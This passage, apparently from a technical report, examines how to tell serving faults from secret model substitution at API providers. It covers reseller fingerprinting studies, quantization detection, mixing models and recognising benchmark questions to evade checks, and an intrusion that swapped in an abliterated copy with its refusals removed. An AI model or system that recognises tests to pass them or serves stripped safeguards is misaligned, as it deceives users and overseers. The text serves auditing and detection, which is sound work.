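The Kimi team fixed the template in the files that accompany the weights. A provider that downloaded the model earlier and never updated those files would still be using the faulty template with the correct weights. A current official template can also contain mistakes. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user reported that the template published with gpt-oss-120b differed from OpenAI's own specification. Fireworks recommends comparing a published template with what the developer's API produces before relying on it.

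### Truncated replies and cache errors

Some faults cut a reply short. Fireworks found that Kimi K2.5 occasionally produced its end-of-text marker while still reasoning, which ended the reply before the tool call. Fireworks reports that this happened in about 1% of cases, and it now blocks the marker during reasoning when a tool call has to follow. On a benchmark with one call per task, a 1% failure rate lowers the score by at most one percentage point. If an agent makes 50 calls per task and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one call will fail in about 39% of tasks.

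Low token limits cut replies short. The original SWE-bench harness doesn't set a limit, so each provider's default applies, and a low default can stop a coding agent before it finishes. Fireworks raised its default to 32,000 tokens to make testing easier.

An overloaded server can also return nothing while reporting success. On K2.5's launch day, a misconfigured gateway at Fireworks sent empty replies with the status code for a successful request instead of the one for too many requests, so customers' software was not prompted to retry. If a benchmark harness marked empty replies as wrong, such a fault would lower scores on every kind of benchmark run while it lasted.

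Other faults affect only long conversations. When some customers' software sends earlier messages back to the model, it records missing reasoning as an explicit empty value. K2.5's template turned that value into the word "None" in the prompt, which made tool calls less reliable. Fireworks now removes these empty values before building the prompt.

Cache errors are harder to see because they can occur even when the prompt text is correct. As a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. If a bug overwrites or misplaces some of these results, the model computes the rest of its reply from wrong values. The longer the reply, the more the model depends on the cache, so tests with long answers are the most likely to reveal the bug.

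### The 2026 verifier suite

Moonshot open-sourced most of a broader suite, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. The suite tests for several of these faults and has six parts, in the order shown. The official scores come from Moonshot's own API.

| Test | What it checks | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Whether the API enforces the required settings | Must pass |
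| OCRBench | Basic image handling, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Preparation of varied images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, which expose cache bugs and quantization damage | 98.4 (average of 32 runs) |
| K2VV ToolCall | Trigger similarity and schema accuracy | Compared with the official replies |
| SWE-bench | A complete agentic coding task | Not released |

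The two image tests use the same temperature and top-p as AIME 2025, with lower token limits of 16,384 for OCRBench and 65,536 for MMMU Pro Vision. Moonshot hasn't released its SWE-bench test because it depends on a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

A provider has to pass the parameter check before the benchmarks begin. According to Kimi, the full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, and a wrong temperature would make most of that work useless. But the check tests whether the provider enforces the required settings, so a provider that lets customers choose their own temperature could fail it while running the correct model with the correct defaults.

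The combination of passes and failures helps locate a fault. An endpoint that fails only the image tests probably prepares images incorrectly, and one that fails only the tool-call test probably has a template or parser problem. A low AIME score is more ambiguous because either a cache bug or undisclosed quantization can cause it, and only the quantization would count as substitution.

Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models and works with the developers of the serving programs vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers to fix faults in those programs. It plans a public leaderboard of provider results, partly to put pressure on providers that don't fix their own faults.

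OpenAI has a similar procedure for its open models, described in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*. It begins with a quick test of tool calling and reply format. A good provider should have no invalid requests and score above 90% on both pass@k, which requires at least one of k attempts to succeed, and the much stricter pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds 95% of the time, five attempts will all succeed only 77% of the time.

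The tool-calling test matters for gpt-oss because these models can call a tool in the middle of their reasoning. The provider has to return the reasoning so that the customer's software can send it back with the tool's result, but providers haven't agreed on a name for the field that contains it. If the benchmark harness looks for the wrong name, the model loses its reasoning between steps. That would hurt performance on multi-step tool tasks but not on single questions.

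After passing, a provider runs AIME with 16 attempts per problem, GPQA with 8, and HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with 1. OpenAI considers an implementation likely to be correct if its scores are close to those OpenAI published. Like Moonshot's suite, the procedure is meant to help honest providers find mistakes, and it has no safeguards against a provider that recognises the test questions.

### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

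Developers that serve their own models make such mistakes too. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's replies had gotten worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in its infrastructure.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

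A general benchmark could hardly have detected the bug at the start. Even if every misrouted reply had been wrong, a model with 80% accuracy would have lost only 0.64 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small with 80% power takes about 62,000 answers from before the bug began and another 62,000 from after. In the worst hour, the same assumption gives a loss of 12.8 points, which takes about 180 answers from each period to detect. The real losses were presumably smaller, because many misrouted replies would still have been correct.

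The second bug, introduced on 25 August, gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. It caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters in English replies, as well as obvious syntax errors in code. Coding benchmarks would be more sensitive to this bug than multiple-choice ones, because a syntax error can stop a program from running, while a stray word may not change the final answer.

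The third bug was in the step that finds the most probable next tokens. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this on Google's TPU chips, and it returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

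Anthropic's benchmarks missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company admits it also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect user complaints to recent changes. The symptoms varied by platform, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, and has promised to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

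The choice of reference endpoint also matters. At its peak, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own API but only 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, and the other two bugs did not affect outside platforms. A tester who used Bedrock as the reference for Anthropic's API could have found a real difference between two honest deployments of the same model.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

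In the next episode, users again complained about declining quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API had no fault, so a benchmark run directly on it would have produced normal scores.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long for replies that the program seemed frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower performance at medium effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It notified users within the product about the change and reversed it on 7 April.

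On 26 March, the company introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for its earlier decisions, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also made the servers reprocess text they would otherwise have had stored, which probably explains why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

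The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most sessions when staff tried to reproduce it. An ordinary benchmark run never leaves a task idle for that long, so adding questions to the benchmark would not have exposed the bug.

The third change, made on 16 April, was a prompt instruction to keep replies short, with a limit of 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing had found no decline. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to this prompt and to have more of its staff use the public version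 of Claude Code.

For testers who use Claude Code as a scaffold, the version number is part of the configuration. Two runs a few weeks apart could have given different scores because the default effort or the prompt had changed, even though the endpoint was serving the same weights.

### Fault or deception

A low score makes substitution more likely, but a fault may still be the better explanation. If 10 of every 100 endpoints had a serious fault, 2 ran a substitute model, and exactly those 12 scored low, the probability that a low-scoring endpoint ran a substitute would be 2 in 12, or 17%, up from 2% before the test. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable figures for either rate. But as long as serious faults are much more common than substitution, a low score without other evidence will usually be caused by a fault.

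The documented cases can't show how common each cause of low scores is, because honest providers are more likely to publish what went wrong. Azure explained that it had been running old software, and Anthropic published two detailed postmortems, but a company that had secretly installed a cheaper model would have reason to keep quiet or blame a bug. Readers must also take Anthropic's word that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, although its detailed timeline makes the account more credible.

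The size of a drop in benchmark score doesn't show whether a provider misconfigured the model or replaced it. Before template and parser faults in vLLM were repaired, Kimi K2 made about 78% fewer valid tool calls than it did afterward, a larger loss than many substitute models would cause. If the score recovers fully after a complaint, the provider may have repaired a fault, or it may have put the genuine model back.

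A specific explanation is more useful because the tester can check it. If Azure's 80% came from running gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, a trusted copy at medium effort should also score about 80%. If the copy scored 93%, Azure's explanation would be wrong. A match would support the explanation but wouldn't rule out a substitute model with the same score.

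## Replacement by a smaller, compressed or different model

When a provider has replaced the model, the change in score depends on how much better or worse the substitute is at the benchmark's questions. A much weaker model can score tens of points lower than the genuine one. A smaller model from the same family usually loses less, and an 8-bit copy of the genuine model often loses less than half a point. A substitute of equal or greater strength doesn't lower the score.

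### Seventeen resellers

Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest known drops in benchmark scores for suspected substitutes when they studied unofficial resellers in late 2025. These resellers sell access to models such as GPT-5, often to customers in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. The resellers use their own credentials and don't disclose where they send the requests.

To find resellers, the researchers started with the 2,113 papers from ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024 that had public code. Of these, 92 had code that called a language-model API, and 21 of the 92 used a reseller. The researchers searched GitHub for other code containing these resellers' addresses, collected any new reseller addresses, and repeated the search until no more turned up. They found 17 resellers in total, which appeared in the code of 187 papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the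 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote the study.

The researchers tested three resellers, labelled A, E and H, which they chose for popularity, public access and range of models. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The researchers ran AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond on all eight models. They also tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat on MedQA (questions from the US medical licensing exam), a legal reasoning task and two sets of harmful requests. They ran every test three times and used the same prompts and settings with the official APIs.

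On the mathematics and science questions, the average drop was 2.64 points at reseller E, 6.46 at H and 9.81 at A. Some models fell much further at A, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points on AIME 2025 and DeepSeek-Reasoner lost 38.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA through Google's API but about 37% at all three resellers, and it lost 40 to 43 points on the legal task.

Scores on the harmful requests moved in both directions. A judge model rated each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1. On one set of harmful requests written in Base64, a simple encoding, GPT-5 mini averaged 0.05 through reseller A and 0.01 through the official API. The set has only 50 requests, so the gap amounts to about two fully harmful replies per run and could easily be chance.

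The drops for Gemini 2.5 Flash are harder to dismiss. On a set of 100 requests with their letters in reverse order, the official model's harmfulness score was 0.90 and the resellers' scores were 0.67 to 0.68, a gap of about four standard errors. The resellers' models may have refused more often, or they may have failed to decode the reversed text, which would also lead to harmless replies.

### Which models the fingerprints matched

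Zhang and colleagues identified the models with LLMmap, a program that sends an endpoint a fixed set of prompts and finds the known model whose replies are closest. The table shows the results. "Distant" means that the closest model was the advertised one, but the distance was more than 1.25 times the official API's.

| Advertised model | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
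| GPT-5 mini | Match, distant | Match | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match, distant | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek-V3 | Match, distant | Gemma 2 9B |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed this check. In six of the 11, the closest model was a cheaper or less capable one, such as the small open models GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In four, it was a stronger model than the customer had ordered. In the remaining case, it was an earlier DeepSeek release. That supplier may not have updated its model after DeepSeek changed the one behind "deepseek-chat" during the study period.

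The researchers also tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so the method's errors can't easily explain 11 failures. But a reseller's software may add hidden instructions or alter prompts, which could raise the false-alarm rate. The researchers' own honest endpoints presumably did neither.

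A failed fingerprint check also doesn't show that the closest match is the model running. LLMmap's best guess for GPT-5 at resellers A and E was GLM-4-9B, but the distances were 20.9 and 23.5, against 13.1 for the official API. Both endpoints scored only 2.2 to 7.8 points below the official one on AIME 2025. A 9-billion-weight model would almost certainly have lost far more, since the similar-sized Qwen2.5-7B solves about 3% of those problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score close to the genuine model on standard tests, but that seems unlikely for GLM-4-9B and GPT-5. The resellers may have been running a model missing from LLMmap's database, or sending hard questions to GPT-5 and simple ones to a cheaper model.

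The case for substitution is stronger for GPT-4o mini at reseller H. Its fingerprint closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, and its AIME score fell sharply. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 3.33% on AIME 2025, against 14.44% for the official GPT-4o mini. The two models scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, at 42.93% and 44.61%, so a customer who checked this endpoint with that benchmark alone would probably not have noticed a difference.

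### How far the study rules out serving faults

The study doesn't rule out serving faults as a cause of the low scores, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't detect every hidden prompt change or truncated context. Fingerprinting suggests substitution in only one of the two largest AIME drops, both of which occurred at reseller A. DeepSeek-Reasoner lost 38.9 points, and substitution is a natural explanation because its fingerprint matched DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost slightly more, but its fingerprint matched the expected model as closely as the official API's did.

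Reseller A may have capped the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. On AIME 2025, the standard deviation of answer length was 1,162 tokens at reseller A and 3,054 at the official API. A cap would reduce the variation by cutting off the longest answers, and it would lower the score without any change to the weights. The researchers suspect such caps at several of the resellers' GPT endpoints, where answer lengths also varied unusually little.

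The MedQA result, the study's most striking, is weak evidence of replacement because Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. That change should have lowered performance most on competition mathematics, but a statistical comparison of replies on AIME 2025 found no significant difference between the official model and any of the three resellers. This counts against the conjecture, although the comparison is not very sensitive and missed 19% of substitutions in the controlled test.

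The three resellers' MedQA scores also fell by similar amounts, between 46.5 and 47.2 points, and in one published example all three gave the same wrong answer in all three runs. Three operators who had independently chosen cheap substitutes would be unlikely to get such similar results, so they may have bought access from the same supplier or used software with the same fault. Eleven of the 17 resellers in the study run on the same open-source relay program or a derivative of it.

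Across all 24 endpoints, a failed fingerprint check did not predict a larger drop in accuracy. When the researchers excluded the three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints, failing the check was associated with an extra 7.7-point drop, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Price didn't predict the drop either. Reseller A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and reseller H charged 9% more than OpenAI for the endpoint that resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

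### A smaller model from the same family

Resellers of secret models leave researchers guessing what is running. Cai and colleagues avoided this by studying open models, which they could run themselves. They describe a tester who sends prompts x and receives replies y. The advertised model gives each reply with probability P_spec(y|x), and the endpoint gives it with probability P_actual(y|x). The tester has to decide between two hypotheses:

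- H₀ (honest provider): P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x.
- H₁ (substitution): P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for at least one prompt x.

Taken literally, H₀ is too strict, because a different chip changes the probabilities slightly even when the weights are the same.

Cai and colleagues tested what a benchmark can detect by running five models at full precision and in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, all at temperature 0.5. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation in percent.

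| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.76 ± 0.18 | 65.43 ± 4.70 | 20.43 ± 1.85 | 22.60 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, FP8 | 62.30 ± 0.19 | 61.64 ± 0.00 | 15.24 ± 0.00 | 20.20 ± 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.17 ± 0.14 | 88.36 ± 1.59 | 35.57 ± 1.82 | 29.55 ± 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B, FP8 | 77.84 ± 0.15 | 87.49 ± 1.97 | 35.61 ± 1.83 | 33.21 ± 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.86 ± 0.12 | 81.84 ± 2.13 | 33.34 ± 0.44 | 28.79 ± 4.70 |
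| Gemma 2 9B, FP8 | 71.89 ± 0.12 | 79.51 ± 1.48 | 32.56 ± 0.64 | 27.78 ± 6.06 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.17 ± 0.12 | 86.83 ± 1.10 | 37.40 ± 1.44 | 30.05 ± 4.55 |
| Qwen2 72B, FP8 | 81.99 ± 0.12 | 86.85 ± 0.31 | 37.66 ± 0.02 | 31.06 ± 2.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.12 ± 0.19 | 35.96 ± 6.41 | 9.01 ± 1.78 | 21.59 ± 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B, FP8 | 58.70 ± 0.18 | 32.30 ± 0.00 | 7.62 ± 0.00 | 22.73 ± 0.00 |

If a provider sold Llama 3 8B as Llama 3 70B, a test of modest size would expose the swap, since the 8B model scored 23 points lower on GSM8K and 15 points lower on both MMLU and MATH. The gap was only 7 points on GPQA Diamond, which is too hard for both models. Guessing among its four options would score 25%, and even the 70B model did little better.

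### Compressed copies

The 8-bit copies are much harder to detect. On MMLU, four of them scored 0.46, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.42 points lower than the original models, while Gemma's copy scored 0.03 points higher. The average drop was about 0.3 points.

The other three columns are less reliable because their standard deviations look wrong. Cai and colleagues ran each of these benchmarks four times. Two of the 8-bit copies had a standard deviation of exactly zero on all three, which independent sampling at temperature 0.5 would almost never produce. On GPQA Diamond, chance should give these models a standard deviation of at most about 3.3 points, but three of the reported values are above 4.5. The runs may have shared a random seed, or the harness may have parsed some answers inconsistently. The 3.7-point gain of Llama 3 70B's compressed copy on GPQA Diamond is therefore not good evidence that compression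 helped.

The MMLU figures can't show damage that builds up over thousands of tokens, because the model never writes a long answer. The researchers instead calculated each model's probabilities for the four answer letters and drew answers from them 100 times, which measures the averages precisely.

The larger, more recent Amazon study by Kübler and colleagues also found small losses at 8 bits, such as 0.11 points for one Llama copy.

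Compression to 4 bits is riskier. An 8-bit integer can take 256 values and a 4-bit integer only 16, so the rounding steps are about 17 times as coarse, although good compression methods offset part of the damage. In the same study, a 4-bit copy and its original disagreed on 2,472 MMLU-Pro questions, or 20.5% of the total. The disagreement rate doesn't determine how far the score falls. If the original had been right on 1,250 of those questions and the copy on the other 1,222, the score would have fallen by 0.2 points, whereas a split of 1,500 to 972 would have lowered it by 4.4.

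A 4-bit endpoint isn't always a substitute, because some models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, have official weights at 4 bits.

Some simple alternatives to benchmarks do no better at detecting compression. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the output of 8-bit copies from that of the originals, and accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. An earlier study had reached about 98% with the same method on different models. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. At best, the replies included the right family and developer, and answers about size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time.

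### Why answers flip while the score stays level

Compression, like the rounding differences between chips, can reverse the order of two nearly tied answers. Some reversals turn right answers into wrong ones, and others do the opposite.

Suppose a model takes a 1,000-question test and narrowly gets 60 of the questions right and 50 wrong. If compression reverses half the results in each group, the model loses 30 correct answers and gains 25. Its score falls by only 0.5 percentage points, even though 55 results have changed.

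More generally, let m be the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the best wrong one, so that it is right when m is above zero. Compression adds an error ε to the margin. Let f(m) be the density of questions at margin m, and f′(0) its slope at zero. If the errors are small, average to zero and don't depend on the margin, then

share of results that flip ≈ f(0) × E|ε|

change in accuracy ≈ −½ × f′(0) × E[ε²],

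where E stands for the average over questions. A capable model usually has more narrow successes than narrow failures, so f′(0) is positive and accuracy falls. Halving the errors halves the number of flips but cuts the loss in accuracy to a quarter. Mild compression can therefore change many answers with almost no effect on the score.

If the errors don't average to zero, accuracy also changes by about f(0) × E[ε], which can be positive or negative. For example, if compression makes a model choose option A slightly more often, the compressed copy could score higher than the original on a test where A is correct more often than usual.

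The flips can therefore reveal compression that the score hides, especially at temperature 0, where random sampling doesn't add flips of its own.

### Providers that mix models or recognise the test

A provider can make any of these substitutes harder to detect by using it for only some requests. If the genuine model handles a share p of the requests, the customer receives replies from the mixture

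P_mixed(y|x) = p × P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) × P_alt(y|x),

where P_alt is the distribution of the substitute's replies. The expected benchmark score is averaged in the same way, so a provider that sends one request in five to Llama 3 8B instead of the 70B model would lose about 3 points on MMLU instead of 15.

Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an 8-bit copy of a model with replies from the original, then tried to detect the copy with a test that compares the text of replies, not benchmark scores. They used 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens. For smaller models, the test detected the copy less than 20% of the time even when the copy generated every reply. Detection was better for larger models, but when the copy generated only 20% of the replies, the detection rate was about 5%, no higher than the false alarm rate for an honest provider. Later methods such as API-TAIL are designed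 specifically for mixtures.

To evade a benchmark, the provider must recognise the test questions. Cai and colleagues suggest that it could compare each prompt with a list of known questions, either word for word or by similarity of meaning. They didn't build such a system or measure how well it would work. Exact matching would be easy because the questions in most popular benchmarks are public, and the provider could store the genuine model's answers in advance. Rewording the questions would defeat exact matching but might not defeat a similarity search.

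Cai and colleagues found that benchmark scores varied little between runs at temperatures up to 1, so a score slightly below the published one could reveal a substitute model. However, a dishonest provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame the shortfall on a high setting.

### Substitutes that don't lower the score

Four of the resellers' failed fingerprint checks matched stronger models than the ones requested, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. If those matches are right, the customers probably got better answers than they had paid for, but a researcher who published the results would have attributed them to the wrong model.

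Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) made a similar allegation about two Chinese developers. According to the report, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, it allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, mostly to Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

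Anthropic claims that DeepSeek searched incoming requests for signs of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then relayed the requests of selected users to Opus. In its report, Anthropic also attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek, but those totals cover everything it counts as copying Claude's abilities, not only forwarded customer requests.

Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently rejected accusations that Chinese companies copy American models on an industrial scale, but it was not responding to the claim about forwarding. China's internet regulator is investigating both companies, according to unnamed sources cited in The Information's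 *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. An investigation doesn't confirm the allegation, and Anthropic competes with both companies.

If the allegation is true, an ordinary benchmark check could easily have missed the forwarding. A one-sided test for score drops would not flag a stronger substitute. If a plain harness had sent GPQA Diamond questions to DeepSeek, the requests would not have carried the signs of a coding tool, so DeepSeek's own model would have answered them. A coding benchmark run with Claude Code as its scaffold might have reached Opus instead.

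Forwarding would also make the developer's API an unreliable source of reference scores. A tester who compared another company's genuine copy of Kimi with Moonshot's API might have been comparing Kimi with a mixture of Kimi and Claude, and could have blamed the honest provider for the difference. Testers can avoid this risk by taking reference scores from a trusted copy of the published weights.

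A two-sided test can detect a stronger substitute, but no test of average scores can detect one that scores exactly the same. Its answers to individual questions may still differ from the original's. If two unrelated models each get 80% right, with independent errors, one will be right and the other wrong on 32% of questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). At temperature 0, where rerunning the same weights changes at most about 3% of results, 20 questions would usually be enough to notice the difference. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so they would disagree less often and the tester would need more questions.

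### How many answers each replacement takes to detect

The table uses the earlier sample-size formulas, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Each figure is the number of answers needed from each endpoint, accounting only for chance variation. If scores from honest deployments vary by more than the deviation a replacement causes, collecting more answers won't help distinguish the two. The deviations for the 4-bit copy and the stronger model are assumptions for illustration.

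| Replacement | Deviation in points | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat for DeepSeek-Reasoner (suspected, reseller A), AIME 2025 | −38.9 | Under 30 |
| Llama 3 8B for Llama 3 70B, four benchmarks | −7 to −23 | 50 to 620 |
| Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o mini, AIME 2025 | −11.1 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B on one request in five, MMLU | −3.1 | 3,000 |
| 4-bit copy with 20.5% disagreement | −2 (assumed) | 4,000, paired |
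| Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o mini, GPQA Diamond | −1.7 | 13,700 |
| 8-bit copy, MMLU, average of five models | −0.3 | 360,000, or 70,000 paired at 8% disagreement |
| Different model of equal strength | 0 | Undetectable from the average score |
| Stronger model, starting from 80% accuracy | +5 (assumed) | 1,000, two-sided test |

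## Altered weights that keep their capability scores

Capability benchmarks are least useful when somebody has changed only one narrow behaviour of the genuine model. An intruder installed a model altered in this way at Prime Intellect in November 2026, and the company has since published test results for it.

### The Prime Intellect incident

Prime Intellect rents out computing power and sells access to open models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to its advisory of 19 November, an unauthorised party replaced a deployment behind that model's endpoint with an abliterated copy of the same model, built from weights that anyone could download. The copy answered the deployment's requests from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours. The intruder changed the weights (w) but kept the chat template, the tokenizer and the serving configuration (c).

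The company tested the modified weights on three sets of harmful requests.

| Refusal benchmark | Original model refused | Altered copy refused | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 | 97.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 | 96.5 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 | 82.5 |

Prime Intellect also ran GPQA Diamond and tau-bench and found the scores "unaffected". It evidently ran all these tests after it had found the weights. There is no sign that anyone ran a check during the 53 hours, but these results show what one would probably have found.

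The advisory doesn't give the scores, number of runs or settings for the two capability benchmarks. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) calls the scores identical, which is more than the company claimed. If the model gets 90% of GPQA Diamond right and Prime Intellect ran each copy once, the comparison could reliably detect only a drop of about 8 points or more. The description "unaffected" is therefore as consistent with a loss of 2 or 3 points as with no loss.

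The advisory also doesn't specify whether the endpoint was serving DeepSeek's September or October weights, or which release the altered copy came from. The two releases differ by 11 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so if the copy was made from the other release, an agentic benchmark might have detected it for reasons unrelated to refusals.

Prime Intellect hasn't disclosed how it discovered the replacement. The incident became public when OpenRouter emailed affected customers, blaming an attacker with administrative access, and one customer posted the email. Somebody already knew before then, because traffic had begun moving back to the original model at 05:38 UTC on 10 November, although Faisal presents the public disclosure as the discovery. A refusal test, a customer complaint or an ordinary security alert could have revealed the replacement. OpenRouter's public GPQA Diamond results came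 from a run on 6 November, two days before the replacement, and another run during the 53 hours would most likely have looked normal.

Prime Intellect reports no evidence that prompts or replies were recorded or left the cluster, or that the intruder reached other models. It keeps no logs of requests, which protects customers' privacy but presumably also means it can't check past replies for ones that should have been refusals. It advised customers who depended on the model's refusals to review their own outputs from those days.

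### Why the capability scores can stay level

A modification that affects only how a model responds to harmful requests hardly changes its chance of answering a chemistry or quantum mechanics question correctly, so its expected score on GPQA Diamond barely changes. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the difference the tester is trying to measure is close to zero.

Refusals can be removed with little effect on capability scores, even though a model's knowledge and its refusals depend on the same weights. Most researchers start from the explanation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). While a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The paper found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one pattern in those numbers. Suppressing the pattern made the models comply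 with harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Answering a physics question makes little use of that pattern, so suppressing it has little effect on the answer.

Recognising that a request is harmful also seems separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises earlier experiments in which models still represented a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppressed the refusal. If the two are separate, an abliterated model can still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuses them.

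The single-pattern account is too simple, though people disagree about how much that matters. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct patterns for different kinds of refusal, yet adjusting any of them changed the overall willingness to refuse in nearly the same way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models and concluded that refusal was less cleanly separable from general ability than in ordinary chat models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also reasons before it answers, but if its scores really were unaffected, its refusal was separable enough to be altered without lowering them.

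The tau-bench result is the more surprising of the two. The benchmark's customer-service agent has to follow rules that sometimes require turning a customer down, and an agent that had lost all inclination to refuse should do worse at this. Perhaps refusing a refund that a written policy forbids relies on something different from refusing to help with a crime, but it's hard to put much weight on the result without the figures.

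A multiple-choice test on dangerous subjects may also fail to detect that a model's refusals have been removed. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) attributes the lack of refusals on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, to the question format. If the original model would have picked a letter anyway, removing its refusals changes nothing that the benchmark measures.

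Capability scores can also stay nearly the same when a model is retrained to refuse more. Huawei and Zhejiang University openly retrained DeepSeek-R1 in this way, including on politically sensitive subjects. The retrained model stayed within 1% of the original on tests of knowledge and mathematical reasoning, as Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*. A provider that quietly served this version as DeepSeek-R1 would probably pass a capability check.

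### Edits that do lower the score

Removing refusals can do a great deal of damage. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, measured it on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and found the most damage in mathematics. Changes in GSM8K scores ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 points, depending on the model and the editing software. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance, but the loss is too large for that. The loss was 26.5% of the original score, which implies an original score of about 71%, and a tester could detect it with roughly 100 questions at each endpoint. Young attributes the sensitivity of mathematics to small disturbances in early steps that carry through to the final answer.

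But two of the editing programs in the same study lowered GSM8K scores by only 0.28 and 0.13 points on average across three models. Detecting a drop of 0.28 points without pairing would take more than 400,000 answers from each endpoint.

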